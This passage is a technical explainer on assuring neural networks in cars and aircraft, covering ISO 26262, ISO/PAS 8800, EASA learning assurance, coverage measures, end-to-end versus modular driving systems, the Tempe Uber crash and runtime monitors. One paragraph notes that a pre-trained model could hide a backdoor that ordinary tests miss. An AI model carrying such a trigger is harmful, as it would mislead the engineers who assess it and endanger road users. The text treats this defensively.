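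Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements concern objects, their positions and how they move, so the contract should apply where the network passes on descriptions of these. For a detected pedestrian, they want the output to include a position, how long it is valid, a measure of uncertainty and the conditions under which the detector should be reliable. They also want the detector to be able to report "unknown". With such an interface, engineers can prove a great deal about the planner, but not that the description matches the street. Checking that still requires people to label what is there and to decide, for instance, whether someone sitting in a parked car counts as a pedestrian.

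### Whether understanding a network shortens proofs

Someone who knows how a network works might not need to treat it as an arbitrary formula when proving something about it. Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea in their 2024 paper *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small Transformers to pick the largest number in a short list and compared 102 strategies for proving a minimum accuracy.

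The simplest strategy is to run the network on every list. For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, that takes 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) runs. A shorter proof can use the network's mechanism, which is to attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. The prover can compare the attention that numbers receive in pairs, of which there are only 4,096, then check the copying and derive a bound for all lists at once.

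Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. This is some of the best evidence that finding the parts of a network can reduce the work of checking it, although the networks were tiny and performed only one simple task.

Their main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors that no explanation accounted for. Suppose an explanation divides the network's score for an answer into 100 terms and is off by up to 0.05 on each. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.5 or less. But a proof has to cover the worst case, in which all 100 errors point the wrong way and add up to 5. If the right answer typically scores 2 higher than any other, the network is almost always correct, but the proof fails. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed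 may have had a similar problem, since thousands of individually negligible pieces could together ruin its predictions. Examining every leftover error would fix the proof but make it long again.

Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the approach later in 2024 to networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every input, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier papers gave no useful guarantee, so attempting a proof is also a demanding test of whether an explanation is complete. In both studies, the researchers could list every input with its correct answer, which nobody can do for images of a street.

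## What safety standards require of an embedded network

A carmaker has to convince assessors with the evidence it can gather now, because it can't wait for proofs that cover every image of a street. Safety standards set out what that evidence should be. Most of these standards predate learned components and assume that engineers divide a system all the way down to small pieces of code, so an embedded network fits their upper levels but not their lower ones.

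### One requirement, from hazard to code

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, engineers start by rating each hazard on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could prevent the harm. Together, these ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D demands the most rigour. Suppose the car in the braking example drives itself and fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path. The harm could be fatal, the situation is common in towns and nobody else is ready to brake, so the hazard gets ASIL D. With an attentive driver who could usually stop in time, it would drop to C or B.

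Engineers then derive a safety goal from the hazard and divide the goal into requirements for smaller and smaller parts. Each requirement inherits the goal's ASIL. The table shows this breakdown for both parts of the braking system, using the numbers from the earlier example.

| Level | Braking controller | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | At up to 50 km/h, do not hit a pedestrian standing in the car's path | The same |
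| System | The brakes take hold within 0.3 seconds of a report | Report any pedestrian in the path before the gap shrinks to 20 metres |
| Software | Send the brake command within 0.05 seconds, leaving 0.25 for the brakes to respond | Do this from camera images, in daylight and with a clean lens |
| Code unit | Return "brake" if the reported gap is 20 metres or less | None |
| Unit test | Gaps of 19.9, 20 and 20.1 metres give yes, yes and no | None |

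Each entry for the controller follows from the one above it, and a reviewer can check every step. Engineers call this traceability. They can start from the hazard and find the code that deals with it, or start from the number 20 in the code and work back to the hazard.

The detector's requirements go no lower than the software level. The program that multiplies inputs by weights consists of ordinary code units that engineers can trace and test, but nobody can say which requirement the 400,000th weight serves or what its value should be.

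The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a UK professional network, describes this gap in its guidance on autonomous systems, SCSC-153B. Objective COM3-3 is that an algorithm's behaviour should be explainable. The guidance notes that learned algorithms lack the "formal, traceable, hierarchical decomposition of requirements that is typical of traditional safety-related software". Anyone can follow the arithmetic to see what such an algorithm does, but it is harder to see why the result is desirable. The guidance also warns that explaining even a large number of individual outputs does not explain the general behaviour, because many learned algorithms are too nonlinear to extrapolate from those outputs.

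### Five principles and where the detector falls short

In 2013 Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly of the University of York identified five principles common to software safety standards in different industries, the fifth of which is about confidence. The controller can meet all five by familiar methods, but each poses a problem for the detector.

Software requirements must address how the software could contribute to a hazard. The detector's requirement does this, though only in words. Engineers must also preserve the intent of the requirements as they break them down into detail. For the detector, much of that detail is in the data. Somebody has to decide which images to collect and whether a person on a scooter counts as a pedestrian, and a careless labelling rule can change the requirement without anyone noticing.

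The software must then satisfy its requirements, which a detector can do only statistically because it has an error rate. Engineers must also find and control any hazardous behaviour that the design itself introduces. In code, this might be a division by zero, which a reviewer can spot. A detector might instead rely on the pavement behind people to detect them, and because nobody designed that behaviour, no design document describes it.

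Finally, confidence should match the risk. For code, standards partly do this by requiring closer scrutiny of its structure when the risk is higher. Extra confidence in a network has to come mainly from other evidence, such as more and better test data.

### How much of ISO 26262 carries over

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) is an early and thorough study of the problem. The standard's software part specifies 75 development techniques, of which 34 apply to individual units and the rest to the architecture. The researchers assumed that engineers would use machine learning only inside units, and sorted the 34 techniques by whether they would still work there.

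About 40% of the techniques, or roughly 14, did not apply. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a network. Others needed adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers step through the code together. Most of the techniques that carried over unchanged treat the unit as a black box, for instance by testing values at the edges of the allowed range. A few test its internals, such as fault injection, in which engineers break a network's connections or change its weights at random, much as they would corrupt a variable in a program.

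These results are less encouraging for the self-driving car than they sound, because most of the standard's highly recommended techniques that carried over directly belong to the lower ASILs, where less is at stake.

Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard should specify the purpose a technique must serve rather than the technique itself. The rule about variable names exists to make code clearer to reviewers, so the standard could require any accepted method of increasing clarity. This would remove the bias towards certain programming languages. It helps less with a network, because there may be no accepted method of making one clearer.

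The researchers also questioned whether the standard should demand a complete specification of every component. People recognise pedestrians partly by comparison with examples, so a full set of rules may be impossible to write. The researchers recommended conventional programming wherever a full specification is possible, and learned components with partial specifications elsewhere. A partial specification, such as a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, could filter out some false detections. At high ASILs, they thought better training data alone was unlikely to reduce errors enough. They recommended safeguards such as using two detectors with different designs and training sets, so that a disagreement between them would reveal a possible mistake.

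### The instability argument

Salay and colleagues' firmest recommendation was that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end networks. These networks turn raw sensor data directly into actions such as steering, without separately designed stages for finding lanes or planning a path.

Salay and colleagues argued that it would not help to recover the missing stages after training, for example by finding a lane detector inside the network and treating it as a component. Such structure emerges during training, and retraining on slightly different data can change it arbitrarily, because networks that behave similarly need not have similar structures. The layers do not provide an architecture either, because designers choose them before training gives them any function.

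The argument is convincing about design. An architecture has to exist before engineers can assign requirements to its parts and stay in place while they revise those parts, and structure discovered after training can do neither.

This argument is less convincing as a reason not to analyse a finished network. The paper gives no measurements of how much the structure changes, and in later experiments the same two functions were separable in ten networks trained from different random starts. The car also runs one fixed set of weights until the next update. If an engineer finds a part in those weights and tests it properly, the result is evidence about that version, even if further training changes the network.

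The main difficulty comes when the supplier updates the system. If the supplier changes the controller's rule for wet roads, engineers can trace which requirements and tests depend on that rule, repeat those tests and keep the rest of the safety case. Retraining the detector with 5,000 added images from a new city, however, may change nearly every weight. The engineers then have to reassess the whole detector, because no internal boundary limits the effects.

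They may not have to reassess the controller, though, as long as the new detector still meets its contract. This supports the paper's recommendation to use machine learning only inside components. In an end-to-end network, the smallest part with a contract may be the whole driving system. Salay and colleagues also cited research in which end-to-end training sometimes needed exponentially more data than a designed architecture. But they warned that a single component can become complex enough to have the same problems. ISO 26262 limits component size and calls for high cohesion, but it is unclear how to judge either in a network.

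### What ISO/PAS 8800 changed

The second edition of ISO 26262, published in 2018, still had no rules for learned components. Two later documents filled much of the gap. ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a detector runs as built but does not recognise someone in a carnival costume. Salay and colleagues had asked for a broader definition of hazard, though their main concern was drivers who trust automation too much.

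ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, directly addresses artificial intelligence in road vehicles and is used alongside the other two. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. It defines a separate life cycle for a learned component. Engineers derive safety requirements for the component, specify and check the data, choose protective measures in the design, test the result, analyse the remaining errors and monitor the component in use. They then combine the evidence in an assurance argument.

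A carmaker therefore no longer has to adapt rules about source code to cover a network. But the new specification still leaves the detector's two missing entries in the table blank. It instead links the requirement to data and measurable properties, such as a maximum miss rate at a given distance. Engineers can separate the model from the code that prepares its images and cleans up the bounding boxes it outputs, but the model itself remains one piece.

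### Why neuron coverage is not code coverage

Standards also require engineers to check how thoroughly their tests exercise the code. One of the strictest measures in common use is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires MC/DC at the highest level of criticality, and ISO 26262 highly recommends it at ASIL D.

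Four tests are enough for a controller that brakes if the detector reports a pedestrian and the gap is either at most 20 metres or closing fast.

| Test | Pedestrian reported | Gap 20 metres or less | Closing fast | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the report, tests 1 and 3 only in the gap, and tests 3 and 4 only in the closing speed. The outcome differs within each pair. Trying every combination of the three conditions would take eight tests. With ten conditions it would take 1,024, while MC/DC may need as few as 11.

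Coverage is informative because engineers write the tests from the requirements and then check which code the tests exercised. If a condition never affected an outcome during testing, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may do something nobody asked for. An engineer can read the code to find out which.

MC/DC is almost uninformative when applied to the program that runs the detector's layers. The program's main decision is whether a sum is negative, and one photograph will produce thousands of sums that are negative and thousands that are not. A single image can therefore give almost complete coverage of this code, even if the detector misses every pedestrian in the next thousand images.

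In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. The Safety Critical Systems Club says such measures may be helpful, especially those that count combinations of neurons, but are not directly equivalent to code coverage.

One reason is that neurons interact. In the earlier example of 40 neurons, one image that turned them all on and another that turned them all off would put every neuron in both states but test only two of the 1.1 trillion combinations. In 2018 Youcheng Sun and colleagues proposed a closer equivalent of MC/DC. Their criterion requires pairs of inputs that switch one neuron, leave the others in its layer in the same state, and thereby switch a neuron in the next layer. Two adjacent layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million pairs of neurons to cover.

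Even complete coverage of those pairs would lack the link to requirements that makes MC/DC useful. If the tests never activate neuron 731, nobody knows whether it responds to prams, reflections or nothing important, or what it should respond to. A high score may also be a poor goal, since Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that increasing neuron coverage led to test sets that found fewer defects and whose images were less natural.

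### What takes the place of internal division

The main alternative in aviation is learning assurance, which is meant to justify confidence in a learned component by controlling the data, the training and the tests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds autonomous flight software, in two projects between 2019 and 2021. One project used a system that guides an aircraft to a landing, and the other used a system that looks for nearby aircraft.

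Engineers often draw software development as a V. The left side goes down from system requirements to code units, and the right side goes up through tests of the units, the software and the system. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a W instead. The outer arms are still system requirements and their verification. Between them come data management, training, a check of the trained model, its transfer to the aircraft's hardware, and a second check on that hardware. These lower levels divide the work of making the model into stages, without dividing the model itself into units.

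For the car's detector, this work starts with the operating domain, the set of conditions in which its contract should hold. Engineers have to define "daylight" in measurable terms, such as a range of light levels. They then use the domain to derive requirements for the data, such as how many images should show children, wheelchairs or people half hidden by vans, and at what distances.

The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests grouping situations by features such as weather, road type and traffic, and checking which combinations the data cover. With five kinds of weather, four types of road, three levels of traffic and three levels of light, there are 180 combinations. Covering every pair of values could take as few as 20 images, but could miss a failure that needs three features at once, such as rain on a motorway at dusk. This is like the earlier example of testing parts that interact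 only in pairs, except that here nobody knows how many features interact.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists the need for better tools for specifying data requirements as a research gap. A data set can also meet a specification that omits something important.

Statistical tests then estimate how often the detector fails within its domain. An overall error rate is not enough, as the example of repeated misses showed, especially for groups that appear rarely in the test data. Suppose that a detector makes no errors on 30,000 representative images, of which one in 500 shows a wheelchair. This is good evidence that the overall miss rate is very low. But only 60 of the images show a wheelchair, so the test shows with 95% confidence only that the miss rate for wheelchairs is below about 5%.

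Developers also have to keep the test images out of training and out of repeated comparisons between models. Cima and colleagues warn that testing several models on the same images can invalidate the guarantee unless developers control it carefully. Suppose a team tests 20 detectors, each with a true error rate of 1% and with unrelated errors, on the same 1,000 images. The best will typically make about five errors by chance. If the team picks that detector and reports its score, the reported error rate will be about 0.5%, half the true rate.

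The detector may change again when engineers move it to the car's computer. To save memory and time, they might store each weight with fewer digits, which can alter the outputs. The W therefore includes tests of the final version on the hardware it will use. It ends with an independent check that the data met the requirements and that the team used the data properly.

Since all this evidence applies only within the operating domain, the system also needs a way to detect when it is outside that domain. Cima and colleagues call for a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks whether the inputs still resemble those for which the developers have evidence. A monitor can feasibly recognise fog or a dirty lens, but it may miss a subtle change that affects the detector.

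### Aviation's rules are still drafts

EASA turned these ideas into guidance, first for systems that assist people and then, in 2024, for systems that work with people and can make some decisions themselves. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's special condition *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* lists EASA's first concept paper as advisory material, alongside DO-178C.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07. According to EASA's summary, it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. It would apply first to the areas that the Act identifies and could later extend to others. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. Ryan also reported that a second proposal would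 adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

A new concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, followed on 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), the paper adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also covers "advanced automation", where the person responsible may be elsewhere or not involved during the operation. EASA accepted comments until 12 August.

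EASA (2026) set out the reasoning in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. EASA acknowledges that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from level to level. Instead, applicants should show that the system performs its function safely within a declared operating domain. The evidence should cover data quality, performance on new cases, robustness and monitoring after deployment. EASA also wants explanations of the system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs, in as much detail as the situation requires. It does not ask for an account of the parts inside a model in either its list of themes or its suggested questions for applicants.

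The industry's own standard is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for aircraft equipment, have worked on it together since 2019 under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. Their presentation about the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), states that the low-level design produced by training is not directly traceable to functional needs. The draft therefore groups one or more models with the data processing they need and treats them as a single entity for assurance. Conventional methods apply up to its boundary, and learning assurance applies inside it.

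The presentation also limits the first issue to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It excludes uses above development assurance level C on aviation's scale from A, the most critical, to E. At level C, DO-178C requires tests to run every statement of ordinary software but does not require MC/DC. The limit therefore avoids the levels at which DO-178C requires the most evidence about internal decisions. Part of the difficulty remains, because DO-178C still requires traceability between requirements and code at level C.

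The first ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date, and the new target is 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the older standards' shortcomings to the shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. It adds that regulators have not yet given applicants guidance on which tools and methods to use to show what is required of them.

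### Behaviour or internals

These rules rely mainly on evidence about how a network performs and how it was built. Engineers disagree about whether such evidence can ever be enough for a critical function without knowledge of how the network works inside.

Those who favour behavioural evidence can argue that a safety requirement concerns what the car does to pedestrians, and that knowing which neurons respond to them does not by itself make anyone safer. Authorities license pilots based on training, examinations and test flights, without explaining what happens in their brains. SAE International and EUROCAE similarly call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

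Requiring explanations could do harm. A plausible but wrong explanation might reassure an assessor who would otherwise have asked for more tests. When Hadad and colleagues checked circuits found by sampling, fewer than half were faithful throughout a small range of changes to the image. The Safety Critical Systems Club also sees a general tension between explainability and performance, so a strict rule could exclude the detector that misses the fewest people.

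The case for looking inside a network starts with failures too rare to measure by testing. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight. The rules do not assign failure rates to software, partly because nobody could verify rates this low. For conventional software, engineers rely instead on evidence about the design. If they have no such evidence for a network, it is hard to see what would replace it.

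Tests also reveal little about conditions they leave out. If engineers knew that a detector relied on pavements, they could predict without a test that it would have trouble on a country road. The comparison with pilots is weaker here, because examiners know a lot about how people learn and make mistakes. A pilot who can land in ten crosswinds will probably manage an eleventh, but experience with networks does not yet justify the same confidence.

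Deliberate tampering is even harder to find by testing. The Safety Critical Systems Club warns that someone could give a pre-trained model a backdoor that causes bad behaviour only in very specific circumstances, which ordinary tests are unlikely to reproduce. Inspection can't rule out every backdoor either, so the guidance recommends getting models from trusted sources. Investigators also need to be able to explain a particular output after an accident. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told EASA that "black box" systems nobody can understand or track are unsuitable.

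The two sides are partly arguing about different levels of risk. For a failure that may happen no more than once in 100,000 flight hours, roughly aviation's limit for a "major" failure, the same calculation gives 300,000 hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would complete that in one year. Behavioural evidence can plausibly support a claim at this level of risk if conditions stay the same, and current methods for explaining networks would add little that an assessor could rely on. For the most critical functions, neither kind of evidence is adequate today, because testing would take too long and the parts that researchers have found inside networks do not yet come with guarantees.

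In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) accept the stricter standard and conclude that learned components can't meet it. Classical assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the network as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that engineers can understand, so that the strongest claims rest on the simpler components.

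This is hardest to do for perception. A simple radar that stops the car for any solid object ahead needs no training, but it may also brake for a metal plate in the road, and an unnecessary emergency stop at speed is also a hazard. The guard may need its own network to tell the plate from a person. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this difficulty and suggest placing less trust in any one learned component, for example by using several different ones or by giving each a very narrow operating domain.

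## Evidence from systems in service

Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to surround a network with simpler components works best if a change to the network doesn't disturb everything around it. Engineers at Google had already found this hard to arrange. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes products whose software modules looked separate but whose learned parts depended on each other. The engineers called this problem entanglement, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

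Suppose a car estimates the distance to an obstacle as a weighted average of a camera reading, with a typical error of 2 metres, and a radar reading, with a typical error of 1 metre. If the errors are independent, training will settle near weights of 0.2 for the camera and 0.8 for the radar. If an engineer then installs a camera with a typical error of 0.5 metres, retraining will swap the weights. A fault that makes the unchanged radar read 5 metres too far will then shift the estimate by 1 metre instead of 4, while the same fault in the camera will shift it by 4 metres instead of 1. The old analysis of sensor faults will be wrong, even though each sensor still sends one number, in metres, through the same interface.

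Entanglement also builds up between models. Suppose a detector places pedestrians 2 metres too far away, and the braking team, which can't change the detector, trains a small model to subtract the 2 metres. When the detector team later fixes the bias, the detector's test results improve, but the car now places pedestrians 2 metres too near and brakes early. Sculley and colleagues call such a stack of models a correction cascade, and warn that it can reach a point where improving any one model makes the whole system worse. Other teams may also use a model's output without telling its owners. If the headlight software dims the beam whenever the pedestrian score passes 0.8, a retrained detector with slightly higher scores will change the headlights, even if it finds the same people.

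In all these cases, the meaning of the values changes while the format of the interface stays the same. This can happen in conventional code too, but only after somebody edits the code, whereas retraining routinely changes what the values mean. The paper reports experience and doesn't measure how often the problems occur.

### Separate stages or one network

A traditional self-driving system has three main stages. Perception finds and classifies the objects around the car, prediction estimates where each one will go, and planning chooses a path. Tesla used to build its software this way. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said in an October 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, that the company had replaced the stages with a single network that takes in video and other sensor data and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. He acknowledged that the older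 design was much easier to debug.

His main argument against it is that the interface between perception and planning is ill-defined and lossy. Suppose perception gives a 55% probability that an object is a plastic bag and a 45% probability that it is a child. If the interface carries only the most likely label, the planner receives "bag" and the car drives on. Passing both probabilities would fix this case, but the planner might also need information about which way the child is facing, or about a ball that has just rolled into the road. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, makes much the same point in *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Understanding AI's independent comparison of the companies, where he doubts that anyone can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

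Errors can also build up from stage to stage. If three stages each handle 99% of situations correctly and fail independently, the chain handles about 97%. Training the stages separately can make this worse, because a perception stage scored on the accuracy of its bounding boxes may be penalised as heavily for an error on a parked car 80 metres away as for one on a child at the kerb. End-to-end training weights each mistake by its effect on the driving.

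Elluswamy also argues that some preferences are hard to write as rules. His example is a car that moves into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. A programmer would have to assign one penalty to driving through the puddle and another to entering the lane, and the right penalties depend on what else is in view. People find the choice obvious when they see the scene, so a network can learn it from their driving.

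These are good arguments for why an engineer might accept a system that is harder to inspect, but the evidence offered with them is weaker. Elluswamy showed video clips, including one in which the car brakes for a spinning vehicle before that vehicle bounces off a barrier into the lane. The clips show what the network can do but not how often it fails. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Alex Kendall, the chief executive of the British company Wayve, reported that journalists rode in a Wayve-equipped Nissan in Tokyo four months after the company first drove there, which is evidence of quick adaptation to a new city. He gave no comparison to support his further claim that combining a learned system with hand-written rules often gives "the worst of both worlds".

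### Outputs for engineers to read

Tesla's network can still produce descriptions of the scene. According to Elluswamy, engineers can prompt it for objects, traffic lights, road edges and a three-dimensional map of occupied space, or ask in plain language why it made a decision. He thinks these outputs give some assurance about safety, but he said the control actions are the only output that ultimately matters in the car.

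The outputs are useful for debugging, but the network's decision doesn't have to depend on them. A network could correctly report a pedestrian but brake because of something else, such as the brake lights of the car in front. Without that car, it would still report the pedestrian but might not brake. Saha and colleagues found something similar in their small networks, where deleting the direction that best predicted a signal hardly affected the task. To find out whether the network brakes for the pedestrian, an engineer would have to alter its internal representation of the pedestrian and see whether the braking changed. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that researchers now have good tools for understanding such networks, but that it is naive to expect an intelligent machine to be interpretable down to a single line of code. He also accepted that Wayve needs a safety case based on the car's behaviour,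 and that more data alone won't provide one.

### Mixed designs

Waymo has moved away from small modules too. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) described the industry's early collection of specialised models as "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. It also rejected using a single network to turn pixels into steering, because such a network's decisions are hard to understand.

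Waymo had explained its alternative in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One fast component combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A slower one, built with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a third, which predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. The components exchange named items, such as objects and lanes, and lists of numbers whose meaning is learned in training. Error signals pass through all three components during training, so the system is both modular and trained end to end. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer, in a remark that Understanding AI quotes, that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a network, not how they arrange it.

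Understanding AI points out that engineers can test such modules independently, for example by checking whether the sensor component has listed every object in a scene. This is an advantage over a single network. But the third component also receives the learned numbers, so a correct list doesn't show what the decision relied on. Any concept bottleneck has this weakness if information can bypass it. A single round of joint training can also change all three modules.

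Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, keeps more of the traditional division. Its *Compound AI* (2025) reports that the company's engineers develop perception, planning and actuation independently, use several types of sensor, and write core safety rules in code instead of training a model to learn them. It argues that this makes the system stable and easier to interpret. It gives performance figures for the company's computer chip, which can process more than 1,000 frames a second, but none for the safety of the design.

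Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, has made the most direct claim about how the designs compare. He told Axios that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they didn't meet its safety bar at the scale it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Few companies are better placed to know, but Waymo published no trial results with the claim. Axios also notes that stricter standards would favour a company with a long head start.

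### Six seconds in Tempe

An accident with a traditional system shows what investigators can learn when the stages are separate. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019). The car was travelling at about 71 km/h when its radar first detected her.

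| Seconds before impact | Perception: what the object is | Prediction: where it will go | Planning: response to the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
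| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Can no longer steer around it; suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres even within the software's own braking limits.

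Prediction failed because the software ignored the woman's earlier positions whenever perception changed its classification of her. It could not calculate her speed from a single position, so it treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a history, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along it. The designers had also made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

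The planning software then made things worse. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so they made it wait one second in an emergency to check the hazard or let the operator take over. They also limited braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly it could build up. Full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach at the permitted rate, but only 1.2 seconds remained before the collision. If braking within these limits couldn't prevent a collision, the software wasn't designed to brake hard just to reduce the impact. The car was still travelling at about 63 km/h when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it hit the pedestrian.

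Because the software recorded the output of each stage, the NTSB could trace the failure to particular rules, and Uber could change them one by one. The revised software keeps an object's history when its classification changes, allows for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brakes at once. In Uber's simulation of the same crash, it recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. The engineers already knew about this accident, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian.

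Supporters of end-to-end training can also cite this table. The perception system had located the woman, but a hand-written rule discarded the positions that would have shown where she was going. A network trained on whole scenes might have kept them. The interface where this information was lost also made it possible to see the loss afterwards.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, not the software. It found that her phone had distracted her, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

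### What investigators can trace in an end-to-end system

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The driver told police that Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software was on. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), found that he had engaged the software, but that data from the car indicated he then overrode it. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

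Pedal and status records settled the most important point, at least provisionally, without anyone having to look inside the network. They would have done the same for a modular system, so the case doesn't test how well investigators can explain an end-to-end network's mistake.

A better test is under way at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In 2024 it began investigating crashes in which Tesla's software was operating in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. It has since upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles, Condon reports. But Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's page were fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction. Nobody outside the agency and Tesla can yet produce a table like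 the one for Tempe, or tell whether the records needed to make one exist.

Engineers could partly explain the failure by replaying the recorded video through the same weights. If they digitally removed the fog and the network then braked, they would have good evidence that the fog caused the failure. Elluswamy says that Tesla already reruns old failures on new networks and uses simulated video to create variations. These tests can identify which inputs matter, but they don't provide a rule that someone can correct. The remedy is probably more training, which may change the car's behaviour in other situations.

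How much investigators can trace also depends on what manufacturers choose to record. In its report on fatal crashes involving Ford's partly automated cars, the NTSB (2026) listed the lack of a federal requirement to record data as one of the safety issues. A system with three well-designed stages would be just as hard to investigate if it did not record what passed between them.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

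Engineers can leave the network undivided and add a runtime monitor as a separate component. The monitor may check the network's inputs, for example for fog, or its outputs, for example for a path that passes too close to someone. If a check fails, a fallback controller takes over and does something simple, such as braking to a stop. Ideally, the monitor and the fallback controller are both small enough to verify by ordinary methods.

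The earlier braking example shows how such an arrangement can give a guarantee whatever the network does. At 50 km/h, the car needs 16.3 metres to stop for a pedestrian who is standing still. Suppose a monitor measures the gap ten times a second. The car covers 1.4 metres between checks, so the monitor should trigger the brakes whenever the gap is below 17.7 metres. If the gap is larger, it will still be at least 16.3 metres at the next check, which is enough to stop. The same reasoning applies at every check and doesn't depend on the network's output.

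The monitor still needs a distance measurement. If it relies on the network's own pedestrian detections, it will miss the people the network misses, so it needs another source of information, such as a separate radar. It also has to act quickly, because taking an extra half-second to detect the danger raises the threshold by 7 metres.

The Tempe crash provides some numbers on a separate fallback. Uber's car was a Volvo with a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. According to the NTSB, the car automatically switched this system off whenever Uber's software was driving, so it was inactive at the time of the crash. Volvo simulated what the system would have done, varying the pedestrian's speed and direction in 20 ways.

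| Volvo's simulation of its emergency braking | Result |
|---|---|
| Warning to the driver | 2.5 seconds before impact |
| Automatic braking | 1.4 seconds before impact |
| Collision avoided, with no action by the driver | 17 of 20 variations |
| Remaining collisions | 3 of 20, all below 16 km/h |

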